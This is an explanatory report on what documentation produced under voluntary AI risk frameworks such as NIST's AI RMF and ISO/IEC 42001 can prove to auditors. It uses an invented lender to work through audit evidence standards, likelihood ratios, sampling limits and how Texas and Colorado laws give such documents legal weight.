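# What documentation under voluntary AI risk frameworks can prove to an auditor

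## Voluntary AI risk frameworks and the documents they produce

A voluntary AI risk framework is guidance that an organisation may adopt to find, measure and limit the harm its AI systems could do. A company can ignore it without breaking any rule, unless a law, a contract or a regulator has made it binding. Companies that adopt a framework produce many documents as they follow it, which they later present to auditors, customers and regulators as proof that they manage their AI responsibly.

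The best-known framework in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The work took 18 months, and NIST says more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed.

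### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers machine-based systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, in any sector. It sorts the work of managing their risks into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, names the people responsible and trains them. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks. Under Manage, it decides whether to deploy the system, which risks to treat first and what to do when something fails.

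NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and the categories into 72 subcategories, each describing a desired outcome in a sentence or two. Under MEASURE 2.1, for example, the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and the tools it used for testing. About half of the 72 subcategories call for something in writing, including 15 of the 18 under MAP.

Nearly everything else is up to the user. The actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may use some subcategories and skip the rest. NIST also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. Even under MEASURE 2.6, one of the stricter-sounding subcategories, a system's remaining risk must only stay within the tolerance the organisation has set for itself. Two lenders could follow the framework faithfully while one accepted twice as many wrongful refusals as the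 other. The 2023 text also leaves open whether following the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. NIST listed evaluating this as future work and encouraged users to check periodically for themselves.

Profiles and a Playbook supplement the framework's main text. A profile applies the framework to a particular setting, such as hiring, or to a technology that many sectors share. An organisation can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it wants to, then work on the gap between them. NIST prescribes no template for profiles. It has published a profile for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure (April 2026). The Playbook lists suggested actions for each subcategory. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

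Version 1.0 of the NIST framework is still current in December 2026, but NIST is revising it and will update the Playbook afterward. According to the notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* page, the White House directed the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would affect at least GOVERN 3, a whole category on workforce diversity. Once NIST publishes a new version, a company's statement that it follows "the NIST framework" will mean little without a version number.

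On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence", so recent federal documents about ordinary AI systems may use the new term. Legal definitions are unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework, separate from NIST's, for testing the most capable AI models. It had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

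### ISO/IEC 42001 and developers' safety frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records through which an organisation runs its AI work. Like NIST's framework, it is voluntary. According to arc42's *NIST AI RMF* page, NIST offers a process for managing risk, whereas organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Many organisations use both, applying NIST's framework to assess risk within the management system they want certified.

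Developers of the most capable models write their own safety frameworks, which are published accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. The developer typically names the capabilities that would concern it, tests its models for them, and describes the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. The developer sets these capability thresholds itself and, at least initially, also decides whether a model has crossed one.

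### One lender and three documents

Tarnbrook, an invented company, makes personal loans of up to $20,000 in the United States with money from a national bank. It uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that each applicant will default within a year. If the estimate is below a cut-off, the loan is approved automatically. If it is above, the model recommends refusal. Tarnbrook has decided to follow the NIST framework and produces three kinds of document as a result.

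A *policy file* contains an organisation's written rules, procedures and assignments of responsibility. Tarnbrook's is based mostly on Govern and sets out how the organisation manages risk (GOVERN 1.4) and who is responsible for what (GOVERN 2.1). A risk committee approves each version of the model before use. An underwriter, an employee who judges applications by hand, reviews every recommended refusal before it goes out. The data team checks the model's accuracy each quarter. The committee also sets a tolerance, as MAP 1.5 suggests: the model may recommend refusal for no more than 15% of the borrowers who would have repaid. The Playbook's suggestions for GOVERN 1.4, in the copy at myctrl.tools, include a policy on documentation itself, covering details such as contacts, the business reason for a system, and its scope and uses, so Tarnbrook also has a policy on how to write the other two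 documents.

*Model documentation* is a record describing a model or the system around it, usually in the form of a model card, which is a short structured summary. Under MAP 1.1, Tarnbrook records the model's purpose and the setting it will work in. Under MAP 2.2 it records the model's limits and how staff are to use and oversee its output, and under MEASURE 2.9 an explanation of the model. The card for version 3 therefore gives personal loans as the only intended use and rules out small-business lending. It lists the training data (loans from 2019 to 2023) and the inputs that most affect the estimate, and it includes a warning that the model is less dependable for people with under a year of credit history. A system card would also cover the cut-off and the underwriter's role. The framework doesn't require a particular layout for either card, though Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) have drafted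 one for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*.

A *benchmark report* records how a model scored on a defined set of tests and the method used. It belongs to Measure. NIST wants accuracy figures to come with details of the method and realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. MEASURE 2.3 calls for results under conditions similar to deployment, MEASURE 2.5 for a record of how far those results generalise, and MEASURE 2.11 for an evaluation of fairness and bias.

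Tarnbrook's data team tests version 3 on 40,000 loans from 2024 that were not in the training data. The model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the chosen cut-off, it would have recommended refusing 46% of the defaulters and 12% of the borrowers who repaid, the latter within the committee's 15% limit. These figures cover only people Tarnbrook lent to, because nobody knows whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. For the fairness test, the team runs all 90,000 of that year's applications through the model and finds that the approval rate for women is 97% of the rate for men.

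The fourth function, Manage, produces more scattered records, such as minutes of the meeting that approved deployment, monitoring logs, and a list of incidents and how staff responded. Companies are less willing to show these to outsiders than a policy or a model card.

### Who judges the documents, and who reads the verdict

Suppose Tarnbrook announces that it "complies with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". Strictly, compliance means meeting an obligation that binds the organisation, whether by law, by contract or by its own enforceable commitment. Conformity means meeting the requirements of a standard or template, whether or not the organisation is obliged to. However, *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) and many company brochures use "compliance" for both binding regulations and non-binding guidelines. A careful reader will want to know which sense Tarnbrook intends and who judged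 that it had met the framework. Four terms for this kind of judgement are in common use.

| | Who judges | Against what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organisation itself | Whatever it chooses, often a questionnaire | A completed form or internal report |
| Assessment | Anyone, inside or outside | Agreed questions, which may or may not have a failing answer | Findings and usually advice |
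| Audit | Someone independent of the work under review | Stated criteria | A conclusion, with the evidence for it |
| Certification | An outside certification body, after an audit | The requirements of a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate with a stated scope and expiry date |

A criterion is a requirement stated so that an organisation can fail it. For example, an auditor can check "An underwriter reviews every recommended refusal before it goes out" by pulling a sample of refusals, whereas "Manage bias appropriately" is hard to fail. The main practical difficulty with auditing against the NIST framework is that its subcategories describe good outcomes in general terms. The auditor and the company must first turn them into criteria, and two auditors may do that differently. NIST also issues no certificate for the framework. An auditor can be internal, working for the company but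 not for the team under review. MEASURE 1.3 requires less independence than that, since it accepts internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system as an alternative to independent assessors.

Self-assessment is the cheapest of the four and the easiest to mistake for stronger evidence. Many of the documentation prompts in NIST's Playbook are questions that an organisation answers about itself, such as whether it has put a risk management system in place. Some commercial products work the same way. Yang and colleagues reviewed ten platforms and found that several use a separate questionnaire for each regulation or framework, including NIST's. With their own tool, a developer fills in a model card, which took participants in their user study 28 minutes on average, and a language model then compares the card with five laws and bills in under two minutes, for about $3. This gives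 small teams a quick way to spot problems early, as Yang and colleagues intended. But the tool examines only a description of the system, so its verdict will be wrong if the developer has described the system wrongly.

The readers of these documents have different needs. Tarnbrook's board reads internal audit reports and self-assessments to decide whether to keep using the model. The bank that funds the loans is a customer for the screening but cannot easily inspect the model, so it asks for a certificate or sends a questionnaire. A court reads the documents after a refused applicant has sued, and it may treat the policy file as evidence against Tarnbrook, for example if the policy requires a human review of every refusal and no one carried out the reviews.

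Regulators may see the documents through the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, including for credit decisions. One of the framework's six pillars is "Assurance", described as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". It includes documentation, testing, vendor oversight, and internal audit. Tarnbrook uses a conventional statistical model, so an earlier OCC bulletin on model risk would apply to most of the discussion. The new framework would become more relevant if Tarnbrook added, say, a language model to read payslips.

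All these readers rely heavily on documents. Most regulatory audits of AI systems use documentation as their primary evidence, according to Yang and colleagues. But the bank that receives Tarnbrook's three documents has not seen any loan decisions. It knows that the company has a rule about underwriters, but not whether an underwriter looked at last Tuesday's refusals. It has an accuracy figure for loans made in 2024 and would like one for this year's applicants. NIST cautions that a transparent system "is not necessarily an accurate, privacy-enhanced, secure, or fair system". What can a reader infer from a policy file, a model card or a benchmark report, and how much more if an outsider has checked it or it is backed by law?

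## What makes a document evidence for a claim

Financial auditors have professional standards for deciding how far to trust documents that a company writes about itself. International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers evidence in audits of financial statements. National bodies reissue it, including New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), whose version is *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026). In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). For claims about something other than past finances, such as a statement that a company has complied with a law, the international standard is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). An accountant who checked Tarnbrook's claims about its loan model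 would probably work under ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent.

IAASB is revising ISA 500. The draft is open for comment until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026), and the target for a final text is the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). At present an auditor must "consider" whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the draft, the auditor would have to evaluate it for accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility where they matter, according to Australia's standard-setter (AUASB, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Information would also become audit evidence only after an auditor had applied some procedure to it, so a folder of AI policies that nobody has examined would contain no audit evidence.

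### Relevance, reliability and sufficiency

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts the company's claims. Its quality depends on its relevance, or logical connection to the claim, and its reliability, or how far the auditor can trust it given where it came from and how it was produced. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

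Relevance can depend on where a test starts. XRB gives the example of a company that may have understated what it owes its suppliers. Checking the debts in its books won't reveal the missing ones, so the auditor looks at unpaid invoices and later payments. The same applies to Tarnbrook's rule that an underwriter reviews every recommended refusal before it goes out. Tracing each entry in the log of completed reviews to a refusal could expose invented reviews, but it would never turn up a refusal that skipped review. To find those, the auditor has to start from the refusals. Timing and level of detail matter too, because a quarterly total of reviews could hide a week in which nobody did any.

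The amount of evidence a report cites can be a poor guide to whether that evidence is relevant. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, each accompanied by technical readings from inside a second model that had processed the passage. The reports cited 10.13 items on average. When Yoo swapped in readings that belonged to a different passage, the reports still cited 9.65, so a reader could barely have told the two sets apart by counting citations. Reviewers judged 39 of the 60 reports with swapped evidence to be largely right about the policy while seriously misusing the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Human auditors may well do better than the small model did.

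### From asking to re-performing

IAASB and PCAOB give similar rules of thumb about reliability. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than by inference or through someone else. Internal records are more reliable when the company has good controls over how staff produce them. IAASB adds that a written record made at the time is usually more reliable than a later oral account. Together, these rules suggest roughly the order below, from weakest to strongest, though neither body gives a single ranking of audit procedures.

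| Procedure | What the auditor does at Tarnbrook | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the head underwriter whether the team reviews every refusal | The head underwriter may be mistaken or have reason to say yes |
| Inspection of a policy | Reads the rule in the policy file | Staff may not follow it |
| Inspection of records | Reads the log of reviews | Staff may fill in the log without reviewing anything |
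| Outside confirmation | Gets the access log directly from the firm that hosts the loan software | The firm knows who opened a file, but not who read it |
| Observation | Watches underwriters at work for a morning | They may take more care with an auditor in the room |
| Re-performance | Has an independent underwriter review a sample of the same files and compares the decisions | The sample may be too small or unrepresentative |

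Inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control works, according to both XRB and PCAOB. An auditor who relies on the company's own records must also test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them so. This applies to both the review log and the list of refusals from which the auditor picks files.

The rules have exceptions. An outside source may be ignorant or biased, and even re-performance only helps with the claim it tests. If an auditor reran Tarnbrook's benchmark and got the same score, that would be very reliable evidence about the 2024 loans but much weaker evidence about this year's applicants.

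### Criteria that a company can fail

The auditor also needs criteria to judge the evidence against. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may accept an engagement only if these criteria are suitable, which IAASB defines as relevant to readers' decisions, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would get reasonably consistent results with them. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Readers must also have access to the criteria.

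ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that a law or regulation is probably too vague if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both satisfy it. NIST's framework has this problem because it lets each user set its own risk tolerance.

IAASB presumes criteria to be suitable when they come from a recognised expert body with an open process, unless something indicates otherwise. NIST consulted widely and may well fit that description, but its framework still seems to need converting into control objectives specific to each company. ICAEW advises companies to do this with ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001 also came from a recognised body, but ICAEW does not consider it suitable for assurance on its own.

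For Tarnbrook, a converted criterion might read: "On the previous calendar year's loans, the model recommends refusal for no more than 15% of borrowers who repaid." An auditor can test that, but Tarnbrook chose the 15% limit and would pass more easily with a limit of 40%. According to the IAASB, criteria written for a single engagement are unsuitable if the resulting report misleads its readers, so the bank should see the criterion itself and ask who set the limit. If only part of a framework can be made testable, the auditor can report on that part alone, and may need to tell readers that the report doesn't cover the rest.

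### Design, implementation and operation

A control, such as Tarnbrook's underwriter review, is something an organisation does to prevent or catch a particular failure. An auditor can ask about its design, implementation or operation, and a document that provides evidence about one may provide none about the others.

*Design* is whether the control would work if everyone followed it. If underwriters see only the model's score and have 40 seconds per file, they could follow the rule perfectly and still miss most wrongful refusals. The auditor can often judge design by reading the policy file and looking at the underwriters' screen.

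*Implementation* is whether the organisation put the control in place. The auditor might follow one refusal through the loan software to confirm that the letter cannot go out until an underwriter signs off.

*Operation* concerns whether the control worked throughout a period. To test it, the auditor needs refusals from the whole year, including the week in December when two underwriters were ill.

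Assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a single moment, as IAASB notes, and a conclusion about a process ordinarily does not extend beyond the period examined. This is a particular difficulty with AI. Developers change models and the software around them so often that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). If Tarnbrook replaces version 3 of its model in October, evidence from the spring may be of little use in judging how many refusals its underwriters have to review, or how hard those cases are.

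### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors give conclusions at two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of endorsing a materially false claim to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether they found anything suggesting the claim is false.

At Tarnbrook, an auditor seeking reasonable assurance might draw a random sample of the year's refusals, check whether each was reviewed before the letter went out, and test who can edit the log. The auditor could then give the opinion that underwriters reviewed the recommended refusals in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the head underwriter, compare monthly totals of refusals and reviews, and read a few files. The auditor would then conclude that "nothing has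 come to our attention that causes us to believe" that Tarnbrook broke its rule.

According to the IAASB, limited assurance ranges from barely more than a trivial increase in readers' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Readers have to judge where a report falls in that range from its summary of the work performed, which is therefore ordinarily more detailed than in a reasonable-assurance report. An auditor who can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason, and limited assurance doesn't justify using weaker criteria. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale, on which auditors rely less on the company's statements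 at each higher level.

### How far a document should move a reader

The evidential value of a document is how much it should change a careful reader's confidence in a stated claim. Probability theory offers a measure of this, the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing the document if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

A reader multiplies their earlier odds for the claim by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the document is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the odds should stay the same.

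Suppose the bank's contracts require lenders to have a person review every refusal. In this invented example, half of the lenders comply. Of those, 95% have a written policy on such reviews, but so do 80% of the non-compliant lenders, because a policy is easy to write. The likelihood ratio of a policy is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. Finding a policy therefore raises the probability that a lender complies from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to about 54% (odds of 1.19 to 1).

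The bank's auditor then re-performs a set of reviews and compares the results with the lender's. Suppose 90% of compliant lenders and 10% of non-compliant ones pass this test, a ratio of 9. Multiplying the previous odds of 1.19 by 9 gives odds of about 10.7 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with whole lenders. Of 2,000 lenders, 1,000 comply and 1,000 do not.

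| | Compliant | Non-compliant | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lenders | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Have a policy | 950 | 800 | 54% |
| Have a policy and pass the test | 855 | 80 | 91% |

An auditor would learn more from finding no policy than from finding one. Only 50 compliant lenders lack a policy, compared with 200 non-compliant lenders, so finding none should lower the auditor's confidence that a lender is compliant from 50% to 20%. This gives auditors good reason to ask for the policy file, even though finding a policy proves little.

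A document's relevance and reliability both affect its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the document would exist if the claim were true divided by the probability that it would exist if the claim were false. An irrelevant document has a ratio of 1 because it is equally likely to exist either way. An unreliable document has a ratio close to 1 because a company can produce it almost as easily when the claim is false.

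### Three copies of one template

Multiplying the ratios for the policy and the test was valid only if, among compliant lenders, those with a policy were no more likely to pass the test than those without, and the same was true among non-compliant lenders. Documents from a single source badly violate this assumption.

Suppose Tarnbrook bought a documentation pack, and its policy file, model card and benchmark report introduction all contain the pack's sentence about human review of refusals. The three copies are no stronger evidence than one, because they come from the same source. A reader who counted the likelihood ratio of 1.19 once for each copy would wrongly raise the probability of the claim from 50% to about 63%. With ten copies, the same mistake would raise it to about 85%, even though nobody had examined any refusals.

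The error is in the ratio for the second document. Once a reader has seen the sentence in the policy file and knows that Tarnbrook pasted the pack into all three documents, the chance of finding the same sentence in the model card is 100% whether or not the company complies, so the ratio is 1. The ratio for the benchmark report is also 1, so the reader's estimate should stay at 54%.

Most documents are neither fully independent of each other nor exact copies. According to IAASB, auditors ordinarily get more assurance from consistent evidence that comes from different sources or is of different kinds. A reader can look for signs of a common origin, such as identical phrases or the same mistake in two places. Documents written by different people can still share a source. If one employee writes the model card and another writes the benchmark report, but both take the 12% figure for wrongful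 refusals from the same test run, the two documents count as one piece of evidence for that figure.

### What a clean sample leaves open

To learn whether a control operated all year, an auditor usually checks a sample, because testing every occurrence is often impractical, as the UK's Financial Reporting Council notes in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. If the auditor checks 60 refusals and finds a proper review for each, the sample supports a weaker claim than that Tarnbrook's underwriters never skip a review.

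Let *p* be the true share of refusals that nobody reviewed. The chance that one randomly chosen refusal has a review is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* refusals in a sample have one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. To find the highest failure rate that the sample leaves open at 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean sample to 5% and solve for *p*:

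(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 records, the formula gives 4.9%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no failures. The table applies the formula to 30,000 recommended refusals in a year.

| Clean records in the sample | Highest failure rate still open | Unreviewed refusals out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 3,400 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 1,500 |
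| 300 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 30 |

If a sample of *n* records contains no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*, unless the sample is very small. The true rate may well be zero. A single failure among the 60 records would raise the highest plausible rate to about 7.7%.

Auditors can also choose a sample size based on the failure rate they are willing to tolerate. In wording it has since replaced, PCAOB told auditors to base the sample size for a control test on the tolerable rate of failures, the likely rate, and the acceptable risk of trusting the control too much. With a tolerable rate of 5%, a likely rate of zero, and an acceptable risk of 5%, the sample size is 59 records.

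The formula assumes a random sample, in which every refusal in the year is equally likely to be chosen. It does not apply if Tarnbrook picks the 60 files itself, because Tarnbrook could then produce a clean set at almost any failure rate. Nor does it apply if the auditor hand-picks files that look suspicious, though that may be a sensible way to find problems. Both XRB and PCAOB state that results from hand-picked items cannot be projected to the rest. The list of refusals must also be complete, and the records must be genuine, since forged reviews would pass as clean ones.

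Even a proper random sample estimates only the average rate of missed reviews for the year. If all the missed reviews fell in one week, they might make up 1% of the year's refusals, and more than half of random samples of 60 refusals would include none of them.

Software sometimes makes sampling unnecessary. The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item when the procedure can be automated effectively. Tarnbrook's auditor could match all 30,000 refusals to the review log in minutes and find every one that lacks an entry. But an entry doesn't prove that the underwriter read the file, so the auditor would still need to re-perform a sample of reviews.

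### Can auditors know these probabilities?

Practising auditors could object that nobody knows what share of non-compliant lenders have a policy. No register of non-compliant lenders exists, and those that regulators catch may differ from the rest. In guidance that supports this objection, IAASB states that the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification" and that assessing the risks is a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

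The objection is right about single figures, since an auditor who wrote "91% likely to be compliant" in a report would give a false impression of precision. But rough ranges are often enough to compare two pieces of evidence. Suppose the auditor estimates that 95% to 100% of compliant lenders have a policy, and 60% to 90% of non-compliant ones do. If the probability of compliance starts at 50%, finding a policy raises it to between 51% and 63%. Suppose the auditor also estimates that 80% to 95% of compliant lenders would pass the re-performed test, and 5% to 30% of non-compliant ones would. From the same starting point, a pass raises the probability to between 73% and 95%. The test is better evidence than the policy anywhere in those ranges. When the resulting ranges for two documents overlap, this method can't rank them, and the auditor has to use judgement.

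Readers may also start from different beliefs. A bank that gives Tarnbrook a 20% chance of complying should move to about 23% on seeing the policy and to about 73% once Tarnbrook has also passed the test. It will end up less confident than a bank that started at 50%, even if both agree on how strong the evidence is.

Most of this objection does not apply to the clean-sample formula, because it requires no guess about other lenders. An auditor who has no figures for the likelihood ratio can still ask how hard it would be to produce the same document for a company that does not do what it claims. The answer can change over time. Once banks start asking for a policy on human review, vendors will sell templates for one, and the share of non-compliant lenders with a policy will rise until having one is almost no evidence of compliance.

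### What silence implies

Companies also leave things out of their documents. Tarnbrook's fairness test compared approval rates for women and men, and its benchmark report contains nothing about age. Should the bank hold that omission against Tarnbrook?

In theory, failing to publish a result could be evidence that the result is bad. Suppose every lender has tested its approval rates by age, publishing the result costs nothing, and nobody can lie about it. The lender with the best result publishes. Readers then assume that the remaining lenders have worse results on average, so the second-best lender gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to each lender in turn, until only the one with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

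Voluntary documentation rarely meets those conditions. Tarnbrook may never have run the test, its template may have had no field for age, or its lawyers may have advised against publishing more than the minimum. These other explanations make silence weaker evidence of uneven approval rates. Suppose 70% of lenders with even rates across age groups would publish the result, and 20% of lenders with uneven rates would. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.30 ÷ 0.80, and a reader who was 50% confident that the rates were even should drop to about 27%. If only 10% of lenders with even rates and 5% of the others would publish, the reader should drop only to about 49%.

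The bank needs to know what similar lenders usually publish and whether Tarnbrook could easily have produced the missing figure. Tarnbrook holds every applicant's date of birth, so omitting results by age is somewhat suspicious. But if it has never recorded applicants' religion, the absence of approval rates by religion is not evidence of how the model treats applicants of different religions.

When an optional document leaves something out, the simplest remedy is for the auditor to ask about it. A refusal to answer a direct request is harder to explain innocently than the original gap, and XRB counts a refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence. If the auditor cannot get the missing information another way, they cannot reach a conclusion on the point, even with no sign that anything is wrong.

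## How voluntary frameworks differ from binding rules

Tarnbrook's policy file has a rule that an underwriter reviews every recommended refusal before it goes out. Depending on the legal setting, that rule may be a plan the company is free to drop, a promise to the bank that funds its loans, or a duty that a state attorney general can enforce. Even if the wording is identical, the setting determines who chose the requirement, who may check whether Tarnbrook meets it, and what happens if it doesn't.

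| Legal setting | Who sets the criterion | Who may check | What happens on failure | What the document can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, such as NIST's framework | The organisation, by choosing which parts to use | Anyone the organisation lets in | Nothing, unless it has misled someone | What the organisation intends |
| Certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A standards body, with many details left to the organisation | A certification body | The organisation gets no certificate, or loses it | Conformity, within the certificate's scope |
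| Contract | The two parties | The customer, if the contract allows it | Damages, or the end of the contract | What the organisation owes its customer |
| Law with a defence for following a framework | The legislature, by naming frameworks that count | The attorney general and the court | The organisation loses the defence | Part of a defence |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | National authorities | The organisation must show compliance some other way | Compliance, unless someone proves otherwise |
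| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | The Commission | The same, with possible fines for breaking the underlying law | One accepted way of showing compliance |
| Law binding a developer to its own framework | The developer, on topics the legislature lists | The attorney general, and in Illinois an outside auditor | A civil penalty | A promise that the state can enforce |

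### Guidance, standards and contracts

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company cannot violate it. If Tarnbrook's underwriters stopped reviewing refusals, the company would be ignoring its own rule, but NIST never required that rule and cannot enforce it. The policy file therefore shows only what managers intended when they approved it. Tarnbrook could still break consumer-protection law by telling customers that the reviews happen when they don't, since that law also covers false claims about voluntary commitments.

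ISO/IEC 42001 reads more like a law because it uses "shall" throughout. Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement for conforming to the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. For example, an organisation shall carry out internal audits at planned intervals. An organisation that skips them does not break the law, but a certification body can refuse it a certificate or suspend the one it has.

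A certificate is better evidence than a policy file, because an outsider has judged the company against requirements the company did not write. But the standard lets the company set its own AI policy, objectives and risk criteria. Tarnbrook could probably get certified whether it capped wrongful refusals at 15% or at 40%, as long as it had a proper process for choosing and reviewing the cap.

If the bank copies the rule on human review into its agreement with Tarnbrook, skipping a review becomes a breach of contract, and the bank may be able to claim damages or stop funding loans. The bank will find out about skipped reviews much sooner if the agreement also lets it inspect the review log. Governments buy AI on similar terms. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain model cards or similar documents when they buy large language models, so a supplier that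 once published a card by choice may now need one to win the sale.

A contract that only requires a supplier to "follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" adds very little, because so much of the framework is optional that a supplier could do almost nothing and still argue that it had complied. A useful clause names the version and turns the relevant subcategories into criteria that the supplier can fail. Such a clause also makes omissions more informative. When Tarnbrook volunteers its figures, a missing approval rate for older applicants has many innocent explanations, but few of them remain plausible if the contract requires that figure every quarter.

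### Defences for following a framework

Some legislatures have given voluntary frameworks legal weight without requiring anyone to adopt them. They do this through a statutory defence, which lets a company avoid liability if it can show that it met certain conditions.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans people from developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, including to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review process while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act also protects companies that discover a violation in other ways, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

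Suppose a Tarnbrook manager had secretly set up the model to refuse applicants from one ethnic group, and the company learned of it from a newspaper. Tarnbrook could not use the framework defence, however much NIST documentation it had, because its own review did not find the violation. If the quarterly check had found it, the company would still need to show that it substantially complied with a framework that has no pass mark. Texas courts have had less than a year to interpret "substantially". The defence also refers to the latest version of the framework, and NIST is revising its guidance, so Tarnbrook should keep dated records of which version it followed.

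Only the Texas attorney general can bring a case. After a complaint, the attorney general may demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, performance metrics and known limitations. A good model card would contain most of this information. The company then has 60 days to fix the violation. If it cannot, the penalty can reach $200,000 per violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring risk-management programmes for high-risk systems. The legal news site LawFuel describes these programmes as aligned to NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The Act would also have given a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following such a framework, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement whose duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado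 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's replacement law removes both the mandatory programmes and the defence. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks losing the defence matters less than it appears, because companies now face clearer obligations and have less need of one. It contrasts following bright-line rules with "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sees a loss of protection, and objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators also dropped the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

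Colorado still relies heavily on documents but now requires different ones. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires anyone who sells a system for important decisions about people to give buyers a description of its intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for human review. For at least three years, sellers and users must keep records that demonstrate compliance. Sellers' records include version identifiers and change logs.

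If Tarnbrook lent in Colorado and no exemption applied, it would probably count as a user, or "deployer", because it built the model for its own use. It would have to explain the model's role in the decision in plain language within 30 days of refusing an applicant, though a notice it already sends under federal credit law may be enough. The applicant could then ask for "meaningful human review", which Tarnbrook would have to offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and training for the job, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the model's output.

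Tarnbrook's one-sentence rule about underwriters doesn't establish any of those things. An underwriter who spends 40 seconds on a file and sees only the model's score would fail at least one of them. The new Colorado law may therefore be better for auditors than the old one, because it calls for evidence about individual decisions, while the old one would have produced programme documents. But it gives auditors less evidence about discrimination, which legislators left to other laws.

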